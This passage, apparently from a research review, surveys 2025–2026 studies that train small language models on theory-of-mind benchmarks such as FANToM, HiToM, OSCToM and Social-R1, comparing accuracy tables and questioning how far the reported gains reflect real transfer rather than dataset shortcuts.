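Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer to less similar material. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets: HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. In FANToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. Accuracy on FANToM rose from 20.5% to 91.5% after training on that dataset. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, all seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Before this training, the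 model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when asked to reason step by step.

Changing just the form of the question removed most of the gain. FANToM also has questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows a fact. The best trained model got 45.9% of these right, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning. Training on ExploreToM alone lowered accuracy on FANToM's ordinary questions from 27% to 14.5%.

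The results on HiToM show why a high fourth-order score can mislead. Here the trained model had seen questions up to the third order:

| HiToM accuracy, % | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, reasoning step by step | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Trained on HiToM | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

This model made fewer mistakes as the chain of beliefs got longer, whereas a model that had learned to work out beliefs one person at a time should make more. This suggests that it had found a pattern in the stories that predicts the answers to deeply nested questions especially well. ToM-RL's success on fourth-order questions could have the same cause.

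*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can reach up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind training tasks by using shortcuts. On four datasets without such shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised tuning by about 6% and reinforcement learning without reasoning by an average of 7%. In ToM-RL, supervised tuning had done as well as reinforcement learning or better, as one would expect if patterns learned from answers alone helped on its tests.

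### Training on conflicting beliefs

In *OSCToM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) tried to make the training stories harder by focusing on cases where someone must keep their own belief separate from one they attribute to another person. A story generator trained by reinforcement learning combined lies, secret observation and double bluffs into 15,000 stories. The researchers then used supervised tuning with LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on stories with first- and second-order questions and then on the full set.

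The headline result is 76% accuracy on FANToM, compared with the 0.2% that the researchers cite for ExploreToM. This comparison makes the gain look far too large, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% without their training:

| Accuracy, % | Llama 3.1 8B | OSCToM | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToMi | 64.3 | 79.5 | +15.2 |
| FANToM | 66.0 | 76.0 | +10.0 |
| BigToM | 86.0 | 89.8 | +3.8 |
| HiToM | 67.8 | 65.3 | −2.5 |

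The 10-point gain on FANToM is some evidence of transfer, since the model was trained on generated stories and the questions in FANToM are about conversations. The score fell slightly on HiToM, which tests the nested beliefs that the second stage of training emphasised. The comparison is also inexact, because the first model is listed in the table as a base model, while OSCToM started from the instruction-tuned version. Some of the difference could therefore come from Meta's instruction tuning.

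### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, used only 700 training questions, but experts wrote them to cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech. The questions include traps for models that match words or rely on familiar plots, such as changes that a character doesn't see. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning, with a reward that has roughly this form:

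reward = format × (a × answer + b × structure + c × content) × length

The answer term rewards the correct option. The structure term rewards reasoning that moves from noticing social cues to interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response. The content term rewards steps that a separate reward model judges to be supported by the story. The length term penalises repetition and reasoning that is too short or too long. Because format and length multiply the rest, a correct answer in the wrong format receives no reward. The weights b and c grow during training, so the reasoning matters more towards the end.

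These are the results for the larger model, along with those for a version that had no rewards for structure, content or length:

| Accuracy, % | Qwen3-8B | Mainly answer reward | Full reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-back questions of the trained type | 39.8 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| SimpleToM | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| MotiveBench, on people's motives | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| HiToM | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
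| EmoBench, on emotions | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| TactfulToM, on white lies | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQa | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

The last six rows are benchmarks not used in training. Average accuracy on them rose by about 14 points with the full reward and about 12 with the simpler one. Most of the transfer therefore came from rewarding correct answers to difficult questions, while the extra rewards mattered mainly for the trained type and for HiToM.

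The extra rewards changed how the model reached its answers. Gong and colleagues had found that reasoning models tend to look for the most plausible option. With the full reward, Social-R1 rarely mentioned the options until the end of its reasoning, while the version without the extra rewards mentioned them early and often. People who checked 80 examples found that this second version's final answers were sometimes right more often than the steps leading to them.

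The 35-point rise on SimpleToM accounts for about 40% of the total gain on the six benchmarks. Because the main character in that test is always unaware of something, a model could do well by learning that characters usually don't know what the reader knows. Social-R1 may have learned this from the training questions about unseen changes. The result could also mean that it learned to apply a belief it could already recognise. GPT-5, which did not have this training, scored 73.6% on SimpleToM in the same study and 99.2% when reminded of what the character knew. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) targets this weakness by training models to write out the link between belief and action as a rule, such as "if Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte."

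Scores on SocialIQa, the broadest of these tests of everyday social situations, hardly changed. The gain on MotiveBench is also smaller than it looks, because Qwen3-8B scored 79.3% with reasoning switched off, about 10 points higher than with reasoning on.

Of the studies that trained models on mental states, Social-R1 provides the strongest evidence of transfer, because it improved on several datasets from other researchers after very little training. However, the training questions covered beliefs, emotions and intentions, and both the training and the tests were multiple-choice, so this is mostly transfer to new datasets rather than new types of task. None of the benchmarks tested labelling of politeness, empathy or hate, so it remains unknown whether practice in reasoning about other people's minds would help with those judgements.
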